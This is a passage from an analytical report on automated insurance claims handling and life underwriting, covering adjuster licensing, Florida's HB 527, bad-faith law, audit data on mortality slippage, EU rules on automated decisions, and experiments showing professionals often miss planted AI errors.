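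In most states, then, an unlicensed employee of an insurer could refuse to pay for a burnt-down house. Where states do require a licence, it guarantees fairly little. A draft revision of the NAIC's *State Licensing Handbook* (2025) describes the examination as a test of "minimal competency". It also says that the insurer is responsible for what its adjusters do, whether they are employees or contractors.

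Adjuster licensing rules can treat the same software differently depending on who operates it. NAIC's *Independent Adjuster Licensing Guideline* (2026), a draft update of its model text for states, applies to companies as well as individuals, so a vendor whose program settles property claims for several insurers could need a licence. In states that license companies, the vendor would also have to name a licensed adjuster responsible for its compliance. An insurer that ran the same program itself would fall outside the guideline, which covers only those who contract with insurers, although the policyholder would face the same decision.

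The guideline is much stricter with human apprentices. They may handle claims for up to 12 months without passing the examination, but a licensed adjuster must review each claim, make the final determination and take responsibility for the apprentice's work.

### One supervisor for 25 clerks

States with special rules for portable electronics insurance give software more freedom than the guideline gives an apprentice. Florida's statute (FindLaw, *Portable electronics insurance claims; exemption; licensure restriction*, 2025) lets unlicensed employees collect the details of a claim and enter them into an "automated claims adjudication system". The statute defines this as a preprogrammed computer system that can take a claim to "final resolution". A licensed adjuster or agent may supervise at most 25 of these employees. A licensed adjuster who is an officer of a licensed company must certify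 that the system complies with the statute.

The limit of 25 comes from state statutes, and NAIC's guideline contains neither the limit nor the exception. Hawaii has the same limit, according to Justia's *Portable electronics insurance claims* (2023), and the Oregon Legislature's *A-Eng. HB 3619* proposed it in 2011. Utah, like Florida, requires a licensed officer to certify the system, as Counsel Stack's *Portable electronics adjusting* (2026) shows. North Carolina adds the condition that an unlicensed employee must not "exercise any discretion" in disposing of the claim, according to the text FindLaw publishes.

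These statutes are a rare case of legislators setting a ratio of qualified people to clerks in a largely automated process. But the ratio doesn't limit the number of decisions, which depends on how fast the clerks work. If 25 clerks each enter 40 claims a day, their supervisor is responsible for 1,000 decisions and has about 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. If better software lets each clerk enter 200, the supervisor has less than six seconds for each, and the company still complies. An app in which customers enter their own claims might need no clerks, although Florida allows only licensed people and supervised staff to use the system.

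This light supervision is defensible for phone claims because the facts are few, the replacement price is known, and a wrong denial usually costs the customer a few hundred dollars. A licensed adjuster can do more good by checking the program's rules than by glancing at every claim for a cracked screen. A house fire is different because someone has to establish the cause, interpret exclusions and negotiate prices. Claims that call for discretion should go to an adjuster, and North Carolina's condition is a good way to separate them from the rest.

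A regulator who wanted a ratio for larger claims would do better to limit the number of adverse decisions each adjuster can make. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, one adjuster can complete at most 24 in an eight-hour day, however many claims the software handles. Certification by a named officer is also worth copying, but the officer should have to renew it regularly and base it on an audit of actual decisions, neither of which Florida's statute requires.

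### Florida's HB 527

In 2026 Florida came close to requiring a person to decide every claim denial. Representative Hillary Cassel had filed HB 527 in November 2025. Sellers (2025) reported in *Florida lawmakers propose mandatory human review for claim denials* that the bill allowed software to assist with claims but not to be the sole basis for denying one.

The version that the House passed, Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), covered insurers, workers' compensation carriers and health maintenance organizations, which are health plans that provide care through their own networks. Only a "qualified human professional" could deny a claim or reduce a payment. The bill defined this as someone with authority under Florida's insurance code to adjust or deny that particular claim, so even a health claim did not have to go to a clinician. If AI had helped to process the claim,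 the professional first had to:

- analyse the facts and the policy terms independently of the AI
- review the accuracy of the AI's output
- determine that the claim was not payable or that the payment should be lower

This is much clearer than the sole-basis test in Iowa's and Nebraska's health insurance laws. An adjuster who denied the kitchen claim from an AI summary, without opening the plumber's report or the photographs, could hardly say they had analysed the facts independently.

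The bill set no minimum time for this work, but its record-keeping rules would have helped an examiner estimate how long it took. Insurers would have had to record who made each decision, the date and time, and the reasons, including any information the AI supplied.

Under the bill, the insurer had to affirm in the denial letter that AI was not the sole basis for the decision. The letter would have given the human professional's identifying number instead of a name. The professional would therefore not have had to vouch personally for the review. *Navigating AI and Claim Handling in 2026* (Davis and Kennedy-Benjamin, 2026), an article from the claims services company Enlyte, instead describes the statement as something the professional must certify.

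The bill also left a gap for low valuations, because it covered decisions to "reduce a claim payment" without defining the baseline for a reduction. If software values the kitchen at $9,000 from the start, the insurer could say it never reduced the payment.

The original bill amended one section of Florida law, and the House committee versions amended three, extending it to workers' compensation and health maintenance organizations. The December draft, Florida House of Representatives' *CS/HB 527* (2026), also applied to any "algorithm", defined broadly enough to include a fixed set of rules for calculating a payment. The February draft dropped algorithms and expressly allowed AI to recommend reducing a payment.

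Dropping algorithms from the bill would have mattered for programs like PxDx, which Cigna says is not AI. A person would still have had to make the denial, but the insurer could have argued that the duty to analyse the facts independently did not apply. Neither committee draft exempted portable electronics, so Florida's phone insurers would apparently have needed a person to deny or reduce claims, but could have kept using software to approve them.

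The House passed the bill 108 to 0 on 5 March 2026. It died in the Senate Rules Committee eight days later, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), and a matching Senate bill died in another committee the same day.

### Bad faith and the duty to investigate

Without a law like HB 527, policyholders rely mainly on the general law of bad faith. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim normally owes the money it should have paid. If it acted in bad faith, it may also owe compensation for distress, the policyholder's legal fees and sometimes punitive damages. States define bad faith differently, but an honest mistake usually isn't enough. Many states ask whether the insurer had no reasonable basis for refusing and either knew this or recklessly ignored it.

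The insurer also has to investigate before it denies a claim. In *Egan v. Mutual of Omaha* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that an insurer had breached its duty of good faith when it cut off an injured roofer's disability benefits without consulting his doctors or having him examined. By the same reasoning, an insurer has failed to investigate if its program denies a claim from an incomplete file, and an adjuster who signs the denial after reading only that file doesn't correct the failure.

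A recent lawsuit against Lemonade shows what an investigation might need to add. National Law Review's *When Life Gives You Lemonade, Check the Receipts* describes two people who shared a home and were burgled in 2024 and 2025. Their second set of claims listed more than 90 items, including three designer handbags they had already claimed for after the first burglary. They say they resubmitted the receipts by mistake. Lemonade treated this as misrepresentation, denied the claims and declared both policies void, allegedly without giving them a chance to correct the error.

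The complaint doesn't allege that AI made the decision, and no court has tested the couple's account yet. But a program can easily find three duplicate receipts, and the receipts alone don't show whether the customer was lying or careless, so someone has to ask the customer. A reviewer who only confirmed that the receipts matched would repeat the program's work, much as Cigna's doctors could do little more than repeat a comparison of codes.

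Injured workers often cannot sue for bad faith. Many states bar or restrict such suits over workers' compensation claims and leave penalties to regulators, and the Texas Supreme Court abolished the common-law version of these suits in 2012. HB 527 would have particularly helped these workers by subjecting workers' compensation carriers to existing state penalties for violations.

### AI records as evidence

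Lawyers for policyholders have started asking insurers for their AI records. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) argues that the document order against UnitedHealth in the Lokken case should apply to other kinds of insurance. It advises policyholders to request chat files, policies on AI use and documents about oversight. Mondaq warns adjusters that prompting software to "find a way to deny coverage" could become powerful evidence of bad faith.

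Policyholders who challenge AI claims handling may not get all the evidence they ask for. Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, by lawyers at Cohen Ziffer, recommends seeking the software's training data, but the judge in Lokken did not make UnitedHealth hand over nH Predict's data or source code. Insurers may also claim that some AI chats are legally privileged. National Law Review cites a federal ruling in New York, *USA v. Heppner*, that AI chats were not privileged, partly because the program's terms let its developer share them. An insurer whose contract keeps its chats confidential would have a better argument for privilege.

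No court appears to have relied on AI records to decide a bad-faith case about property or workers' compensation claims. In a discrimination case, *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners allege that automated screening subjects their claims to extra scrutiny and delay. In 2023 a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case continue under the Fair Housing Act, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

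In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to settle an investigation by 45 states into its use of Colossus, an older program that values injury claims. Regulators criticized the company for adjusting the program's settings inconsistently across regions. An adjuster handling one claim would have struggled to notice the inconsistency, which shows up only when someone compares many claims. A policyholder who suspects that software undervalued a loss may therefore learn more from the program's settings and its results on similar claims than from the adjuster's notes.

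## Life and health insurance underwriting without an underwriter

Many American life insurers use accelerated underwriting, in which software accepts applicants whose records look healthy and an underwriter considers the rest. Lemonade handles claims similarly, with software paying simple ones and passing harder ones to a person. A life insurer may not lose money on a mistaken acceptance until the customer dies 15 years later, and it may never learn of a mistaken refusal. Insurers therefore audit samples of their decisions, mainly to find customers who are paying too little.

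In the United States, automated underwriting is mostly confined to life insurance because health insurers can no longer judge individual applicants by their health. Private health insurers in much of Europe still can, and the European Union's rules on automated underwriting cover both them and life insurers.

### From the application to an offer

Under full underwriting, an applicant for a large life policy has a short medical examination with blood and urine tests. An underwriter reads the results, often asks for the doctor's records, and puts the applicant in a risk class that sets the price. The classes run from the cheapest, which may have a name like "super preferred", through other preferred classes and standard to a range of surcharged classes. The underwriter refuses applicants whose risk is too high for any class.

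Suppose a 35-year-old woman applies online for a $500,000 policy that pays out if she dies within 20 years. The software first checks whether her age and the policy amount qualify for the fast route. *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* (Klein and Li, 2023) found that the most common upper limits were age 60 and $1 million. By 2024 the average maximum policy amount had reached $2.5 million, according to *Accelerated underwriting trends*, a survey by Munich Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures insurers).

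The applicant answers health questions and lets the insurer retrieve her records. These normally include her prescription history, her driving record and a report from MIB, an exchange through which insurers share coded information from earlier applications. Over half of the programmes in Munich Re's survey also use credit data, and most use some digital medical records, such as past laboratory results. The software applies fixed rules to this information, such as sending anyone who takes insulin to an underwriter. Many insurers add a predictive model that scores the applicant's risk of death.

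If she passes, the insurer can offer her a policy in a particular risk class within minutes. If she doesn't, an underwriter takes over and may approve her based on the records, write to her doctor or ask for the full examination. Some programmes don't refer applicants to an underwriter. Munich Re notes that they waive the examination for everyone and automatically refuse applicants who don't meet their criteria.

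The difference matters if the software misreads a record. The woman takes metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, but doctors prescribe it mostly for diabetes. If the software treats the drug as a sign of diabetes, an underwriter who contacts her doctor can correct the mistake, but nobody will correct it if the programme refuses her automatically.

Most applications still reach an underwriter. In Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025) of 30 American insurers, about 12 percent of applications qualified for a fully automated decision. Another 47 percent qualified for an accelerated route that was not fully automated, and 41 percent went through traditional underwriting. Accelerated decisions took nine days on average, and traditional ones took 28.

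Munich Re's figure for accelerated underwriting with no underwriter is similar, at 11 percent. The insurers it surveyed predicted on average that software alone would underwrite 49 percent of their business by 2030. That looks optimistic, since Munich Re found that the overall share of applicants who avoid an examination had barely changed since 2020.

### Random holdouts and post-issue audits

Insurers check the fast route in two main ways. In a random holdout, the insurer picks some applicants who qualify to skip the examination, perhaps every 25th, and examines them anyway before making a final offer. It then compares the risk class from full underwriting with the one the fast route would have given. In a post-issue audit, the insurer sells the policy first and then orders the customer's medical records, which an underwriter uses to decide which class the customer should have been in.

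Klein and Li found that in 2022 insurers held out an average of 4 percent of eligible applications and audited 6 percent after issuing the policies. Gen Re reports that by 2025, 59 percent of insurers were using random holdouts, 41 percent were ordering doctors' statements after issue, and 14 percent used no such control.

The two audits find different problems. Blood and urine tests reveal cotinine, a by-product of nicotine, which a doctor's notes often don't mention. In audits that Munich Re collected, 40 percent of the tobacco users had not disclosed their use. Medical records are better at revealing past illness and drug or alcohol problems, which can lead an insurer to refuse coverage. Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* lists height and weight as the most common source of error in both audits, though these errors usually change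 the price only slightly.

Holdouts can understate how many applicants full underwriting would refuse, because applicants can withdraw when the insurer asks for blood. About 10 percent do, and people who have lied about their health have the most reason to. Suppose full underwriting would refuse 2 percent of those who complete the examination and 20 percent of those who withdraw. It would then refuse 3.8 percent of everyone selected, nearly double the 2 percent the audit shows. Everyone selected would otherwise have received a policy.

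A post-issue audit can lead an insurer to cancel a customer's policy. American life insurers can generally do so within the policy's first two years if the application contained a material misstatement. Of the 15 insurers in Klein and Li's survey that ran post-issue audits, five said they always cancel when an audit shows they should have refused the applicant, and ten said they sometimes do. A cancellation can be worse for the customer than an initial refusal, because she may have given up an older policy or become too ill to buy another. One insurer said its chief or assistant chief underwriter reviews each such case before it decides. Such a review is a sensible minimum when the audit began with a records search that could be wrong.

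### How many applicants end up in the wrong class

Seeman and Herzog (2024), who work for the American life business of the reinsurer Munich Re, conducted the largest study. In *Accelerated Underwriting*, they pooled random audits of more than 33,000 people who applied to 30 programmes between 2013 and 2023. Klein and Li work for Milliman, an actuarial consultancy that the Society of Actuaries hired for its survey. Four of the society's member sections sponsored that survey. Gen Re, another reinsurer, conducted its own.

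| Study | Evidence | Same risk class as the audit | Estimated extra mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeman and Herzog, holdouts | Audits from 16 programmes | 77% | 12% |
| Seeman and Herzog, post-issue audits | Audits from 18 programmes | 86% | 15% |
| Klein and Li, holdouts in 2022 | Averages from 15 insurers | 71% | 17% |
| Klein and Li, post-issue audits in 2022 | Averages from 6 insurers | 86% | 9% |
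| Gen Re | Estimates by 26 insurers | Not reported | 6% to 15% at about two-thirds of insurers |

Extra mortality, which insurers call "mortality slippage", is the percentage increase in expected deaths under the fast route compared with full underwriting. If an insurer would expect 1,000 deaths with full underwriting, 12 percent extra mortality means about 1,120 with the fast route. This is approximate because Seeman and Herzog compare the present value of future claims, which gives more weight to earlier deaths and larger policies.

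None of the studies counted actual deaths. The researchers took the risk class from each audit, assumed a death rate for it, and calculated the difference. Most of the programmes started in 2017 or 2018 and sold largely to young, healthy people, so few customers have died. *Surprise Findings* (2026), from another reinsurer, PartnerRe, says insurers are still "many years away" from credible direct evidence.

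Companies also differ widely from the averages. In Klein and Li's 2022 holdout data, estimated extra mortality ranged from minus 4 percent at one insurer to 70 percent at another. Seeman and Herzog found that extra mortality was higher for men and for older applicants. It had also risen in more programmes than it had fallen in, perhaps because applicants and agents had learned that many people no longer have to give blood.

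All these companies have a commercial interest in accelerated underwriting. Reinsurers share the losses when customers die early, but they also sell advice on it. PartnerRe's laboratory data came from ExamOne, which sells examinations to insurers and so benefits if skipping them looks expensive, but surveys with no link to an examination company give estimates of the same order. Still, an insurer should rely mainly on its own audits, provided they are large enough. The Society of Actuaries' *Confusing the Matrix* gives an example in which an audit of 300 cases appears consistent with the 8 percent extra mortality assumed in the price, while an audit of 3,000 shows that the true figure is higher.

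### The cost of skipping the examination

Klein and Li's method can be used to calculate what the errors cost. They assumed a death rate for each audit result, relative to the risk class the fast route had assigned. The table uses a hypothetical $1,000 in claims per policy, in today's money, as what the insurer would expect after full underwriting. The shares and death rates are Klein and Li's for random holdouts in 2022.

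| Result of the examination | Share of applicants | Assumed death rate | Effect on average cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better class | 8% | 75% | −$20.00 |
| Same class | 71% | 100% | $0 |
| Up to two classes worse | 13% | 125% | +$32.50 |
| More than two classes worse | 3% | 200% | +$30.00 |
| Undisclosed smoker | 3% | 200% | +$30.00 |
| Refused or postponed | 2% | 600% | +$100.00 |
| All applicants | 100% | 117% | +$172.50 |

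The 2 percent whom full underwriting would have refused or postponed account for $100 of the $172.50. The result therefore depends heavily on how many such people get through and how soon they die. Klein and Li based the 600 percent figure on experience and judgement. PartnerRe's best estimate is 550 percent, which would reduce the total to $162.50.

InsuranceNewsNet's *An End To Paramed Exams In The Future?* cites research by the consultancy Aite that priced an examination and its laboratory analysis at $55 each. At that $110 total, examining everyone would save this insurer a net $62 or so per policy. The saving disappears if expected claims are below about $640 per policy, because 17.25 percent of $640 is $110. Prices may well have risen since, which would raise the break-even point.

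Young applicants buying small policies usually fall below that point. *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* (Hu and Kocisak, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old man who buys a $250,000, 20-year policy. The software puts him in the super preferred class when he belongs in standard, and the mistake costs the insurer $69. If one in five such customers had an error of that size, the average cost would be about $14 per policy, far less than an examination costs. This average excludes the rare customer who should have been refused and would cost much more.

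For older men with large policies, the examination usually saves the insurer more than it costs. PartnerRe's *The Volatility Effect of Declinable Labs in Small Sample Sizes* simulates 1,000 ten-year policies for men aged 50, averaging $1 million each. It estimates the cost of insuring men with any of six test results bad enough to justify refusal. That cost depends on how many of these men digital records catch without an examination.

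| Share of unacceptable test results that records catch | Typical number missed | Typical cost | Cost of 1,000 examinations at $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80%, the current average | 9 | $261,750 | $110,000 |
| 75% to 90% | 4 | $123,000 | $110,000 |
| 90% to 95% | 2 | $46,550 | $110,000 |

Better records could therefore replace the examination even for this group. In a Munich Re test on more than 800 files, adding electronic health records raised the share of applicants who could get an immediate decision from 68 to 79 percent. The records also led the insurer to refuse 4 percent of cases that would otherwise have received an offer, and to send another 8 percent to an underwriter. Only about a quarter of programmes were using these records routinely in 2024, partly because insurers often found no record for the applicant or an incomplete one.

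Insurers also skip examinations to increase sales. Gen Re found that 86 percent of applicants approved by an automated process took the policy, compared with 63 percent of those approved after full underwriting. The two groups differ in health and price, so the gap is only partly due to speed. But an insurer could reasonably accept some extra deaths in exchange for more customers, and Hu and Kocisak argue that it should judge its programme by whether the additional business covers the loss.

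### The applicants these audits miss

When an examination would have put a customer in a better class, the insurer collects a premium for a higher risk than it has taken on. The calculation counts this overcharge as a saving, which lowers the insurer's estimate of extra mortality, so a programme could improve its figure by overcharging more people.

Holdouts detect this error, but they correct it only for the applicants who are examined. In Klein and Li's survey, 8 percent of the applicants examined in 2022 should have been in a better class. At that rate, an insurer that holds out 4 percent of 10,000 fast-route applicants will find about 32 such people among the 400 it examines and can correct their price before making the offer. About 768 others will pay too much. Munich Re says the main reasons for these errors are credit-based scores and height and weight. Customers can check their own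 weight, but they are unlikely to discover that a credit-based score put them in the wrong class.

Post-issue audits rarely find applicants who were overcharged. Seeman and Herzog report that such applicants turned up nine times as often in holdouts as in audits. Munich Re explains that insurers typically design post-issue audits to look for misrepresentation or another reason to assess the customer more harshly. Underwriters doing these audits have no particular reason to look for evidence that a price should fall.

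Neither audit covers people the software refused, such as the woman on metformin, because a holdout draws from applicants who qualified for the fast route and a post-issue audit draws from policies the insurer sold. If the insurer usually refers doubtful cases to an underwriter, she may only have to give blood and wait a few more weeks, but if it refuses her automatically, it will never learn that she didn't have diabetes.

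This gap will grow as insurers retrieve more medical data. Hu, Pickett and Waas explain in *Assessing Mortality Impact of Digital Underwriting Evidence* (2025) that the usual way of calculating extra mortality leaves out applicants whom the fast route refused. That mattered little when insurers had only a few records, because almost everyone the fast route refused would have failed full underwriting too. With complete health records, software can find reasons to refuse people who would have passed an examination. Hu and colleagues, who work for the reinsurer RGA, therefore give a range of estimates, from assuming that the extra refusals have no value to assuming that each one keeps out a bad risk, but their study doesn't show which refusals were right.

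An insurer could find out by putting a random sample of the applicants it automatically refused through full underwriting and offering coverage to those who pass. This would cost the insurer about $110 per person plus the underwriter's time. It would gain some profitable customers, which would offset part of the cost, but none of the surveys describes an insurer doing this.

### What American regulators require

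No general American rule entitles a life insurance applicant to have a person review a refusal. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an insurer that refuses her or charges her more because of a report it bought has to tell her so and identify the company that supplied the report. She can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. This would help if a prescription report had confused her with another patient, but not if the report correctly showed that she takes metformin and the software drew the wrong conclusion from it.

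Colorado has gone further than most states in regulating the software itself. A 2021 law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or algorithms and models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Under the state's regulation for life insurers, which took effect in November 2023, they must keep an inventory of the data and models they use, test them, monitor them for declining performance and make senior managers and the board responsible for them. They also need a process for answering consumers' complaints that gives people enough information to act on an adverse decision.

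A draft that Colorado published in 2023 shows what the testing could involve. Life insurers would have estimated each applicant's race from their name and address, since they don't normally ask for it, and compared approval rates between groups. If they found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points, they would have run further tests to find which data caused it. Such a test can reveal a harmful pattern that no underwriter would notice in a single file, but not a mistake that affects people at random. It would miss the metformin error unless that error affected one group more than others.

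New York's insurance regulator addressed similar issues in July 2024 guidance on underwriting and pricing in all kinds of insurance. An insurer should check whether its system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer needs a legitimate reason for using the system and has to look for a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose. The insurer remains responsible for software it bought from a vendor.

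New York's guidance is more useful than Colorado's regulation to someone contesting a particular refusal. The insurer must give the specific reasons for an adverse decision and the source of the information behind it, and can't withhold them by claiming that a vendor's algorithm is secret. If the letter to our applicant says her prescriptions indicate diabetes, she can send a note from her doctor. The guidance doesn't require anyone qualified to read the note, though an insurer that ignored the note would find the refusal hard to defend.

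Neither state defines meaningful human involvement in an individual underwriting decision. Both rely on testing, documentation and accountable managers for the system as a whole. This is a reasonable way to find discrimination, but it leaves an applicant with fewer rights than a patient has in the many states that require a clinician to decide medical necessity denials. Regulators are still collecting basic information. On the 2026 reporting form from NAIC (2025), life insurers state whether they used accelerated underwriting and, if they did, answer further questions about it.

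### The European right to human intervention

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of life cover would almost certainly qualify, and a large surcharge probably would too. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads the article as a prohibition, so the applicant doesn't have to object first.

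Exceptions cover automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorized by law, or made with her explicit consent. Life and health insurers face an extra restriction because they use health data. To base a fully automated decision on such data, they generally need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful if the insurer offers no other way to apply.

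An insurer that relies on consent or contractual necessity must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A European insurer can therefore lawfully use the software in two ways. It can have an underwriter make the decision, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply, or it can automate the decision under an exception and have a person reconsider it on request. The second is cheaper because few people will ask, but, as with appeals generally, nobody examines the refusals that applicants accept.

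Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a decision counts as human only if the underwriter's involvement is meaningful and not a "token gesture". The underwriter needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an underwriter sees only "probable diabetes: refuse" and confirms it, they have not considered the relevant data, so the decision is still automated in law. Imsirovic's test for meaningful review is similar, but he also mentioned time.

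### The SCHUFA ruling

Insurers often buy their scores from another company, and until 2023 it was unclear whether that company had any duties under Article 22. The Court of Justice addressed this in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. When she asked SCHUFA for details, it told her only her score and, in general terms, how it calculated scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

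In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's step counted as a decision, the borrower would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank didn't know how the score had been calculated. The agency did know, but it would not have to explain the score to her.

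The same reasoning should apply to a company that sells mortality scores to life insurers. If underwriters almost always refuse applicants with a low score, the vendor may itself be making automated decisions and need an exception under Article 22, even if an underwriter later signs the decision. Insurers and vendors therefore have a reason to record what else underwriters considered and how often they departed from the score.

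The court didn't say how much reliance is too much. Underwriters who almost always follow a score may be accepting it without thought or agreeing with it after proper review, so a court would have to look at how they worked. The ruling also leaves some doubt about scores that an insurer calculates itself. The same company then produces the score and makes the decision, and the main issue is again whether the underwriter was meaningfully involved.

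The court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case brought by an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to a comprehensible account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims the details are a trade secret must show them to the regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

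In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for insurers to justify automation in general, but the separate restriction on health data would still be an obstacle to automating most life and health underwriting.

### Oversight under the AI Act

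The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems for "risk assessment and pricing" of individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. Its high-risk list does not include home or motor insurance. The duties for life and health insurance systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under most of the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so an insurer could keep an old model for years without meeting those rules.

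The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The insurer that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also assess the system's likely effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. An insurer that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

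The Act doesn't require a person to check every application. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a database, it normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for insurance. A team of underwriters who monitored results, examined doubtful cases and could suspend the model might therefore satisfy the oversight duty, even though no person decided most applicants' cases. The GDPR would still apply to each of those applicants.

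Someone who receives an adverse decision based on a high-risk system will also be able to ask the insurer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right to human intervention, this right covers decisions a person made with the software's help.

The rules lead to different results if an underwriter sees only a vendor's score and the words "probable diabetes" and refuses the woman on metformin after 20 seconds.

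| Rule | Does the underwriter's involvement satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Colorado's regulation | It sets no standard for reviewing an individual application |
| New York's guidance | It sets no such standard either, but the insurer must tell her the specific reason |
| GDPR Article 22 | No, because the underwriter didn't consider the relevant data; the refusal counts as automated |
| SCHUFA ruling | Probably not, if underwriters nearly always follow the score; the vendor then has duties too |
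| AI Act, from December 2027 | Uncertain, because it depends on the underwriter's training, authority and ability to interpret the score |

The AI Act is also narrower than the GDPR in one respect, because its definition of AI leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people. An insurer whose software refuses everyone on metformin under a fixed rule could therefore fall outside it. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any automated processing of personal data, however simple, and already binds insurers. It gives stronger protection to a European applicant whom software has wrongly refused, but only if she knows about it and asks for a person to review the decision.

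## Experiments on whether reviewers catch automated errors

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, California's SB 1120 and Medicare's WISeR pilot all depend on a person noticing when software is wrong. Experiments testing how often people do, most of them in medicine, suggest that professionals accept many wrong recommendations, including some in cases they would have got right alone.

### Planting known errors

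Experimenters often measure detection rates by planting errors in cases whose right answers they already know. Suppose a panel agrees on the right result for 200 old claims. The experimenter changes the software's recommendation to a wrong one in 40 of them, makes sure it is right in the other 160, and gives all 200 to nurses who review claims. If the nurses correct 24 of the 40, the detection rate is 60 percent. If they also change eight of the 160 right recommendations to wrong ones, the false correction rate is 5 percent.

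Another group of nurses has to judge the same claims without seeing any recommendation. If they get 34 of the 40 right, or 85 percent, the wrong recommendations lowered the first group's accuracy by 25 percentage points, probably through automation bias. If they get only 24 right, the claims themselves were hard, and hiding the recommendation would not help. Forty planted errors also give only a rough estimate, since a measured rate of 60 percent is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 45 to 75 percent.

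Some researchers use the software's own mistakes instead. This is more realistic, but the researchers can't control the number of errors or how obvious they are.

### Experiments with coders

No published experiment appears to have planted errors to test whether claims reviewers, adjusters or insurance underwriters catch them. Coders have taken part in a few trials of coding software, but these measured speed, satisfaction or overall accuracy.

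Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, had 15 coders from Norway and Sweden each code 20 discharge summaries. For half of the summaries, a program called Easy-ICD suggested five to seven codes. On longer summaries, the suggestions cut the median time from 270 seconds to about 122. Accuracy was 67 percent with suggestions and 62 percent without on longer summaries, and 70 and 60 percent on shorter ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even with the program, the coders' codes differed from the answer key on about three summaries in ten. The accuracy figures don't show how many of those differences came from accepting a bad suggestion.

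In a larger trial, described in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten certified coders at a working hospital in Taiwan for 13 weeks and more than 10,000 discharge summaries. Coding was faster with each of three AI models, and the researchers report that accuracy did not fall. They designed the trial to study time and satisfaction, so it provides little evidence on whether coders catch AI errors. The share of summaries that coders completed with AI rose from 37 percent in October to 91 percent in December, so a hospital that tests its coders only in the first weeks may miss habits that form later.

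Suggestions may also affect good and weak coders differently. *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* reports an experiment in which the median F1 score of eight coders rose from 0.83 to 0.92 with software suggestions. The weakest coder improved from 0.65 to 0.89, but the best fell from 0.98 to 0.95. With so few people, that fall could easily be chance.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Researchers have tested physicians more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These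 physicians put the right diagnosis first in 76 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for those given error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18 percentage points.

This average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the advice in the first group was sound. If both groups did equally well when the advice was sound, and all the cases were equally hard, physicians in the first group were right only about 62 percent of the time when the advice was wrong. That figure isn't a detection rate, because some participants never saw the errors. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent consulted ChatGPT. The comparison group also had good advice instead of none, so part of the gap between the groups reflects help that the first group didn't get.

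Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report the figures needed to calculate a detection rate. In their experiment, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the software's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. The errors were ones the software actually made. The table rearranges the published counts.

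| Software's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

When the software was wrong, the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of 92 decisions, a detection rate of 34 percent. They had been right in 48 of those decisions before they saw the software's answer. The false correction rate was 10 percent (67 of 644).

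The software helped the physicians, who corrected 110 of their own wrong answers after seeing its output and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. But they finished with 128 errors, more than the 92 they would have made by accepting all the software's answers. They removed 31 of the software's mistakes and added 67 of their own. A hospital or insurer might still want such a review if the mistakes it removes do much more harm than the ones it adds.

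### When a person should decide alone

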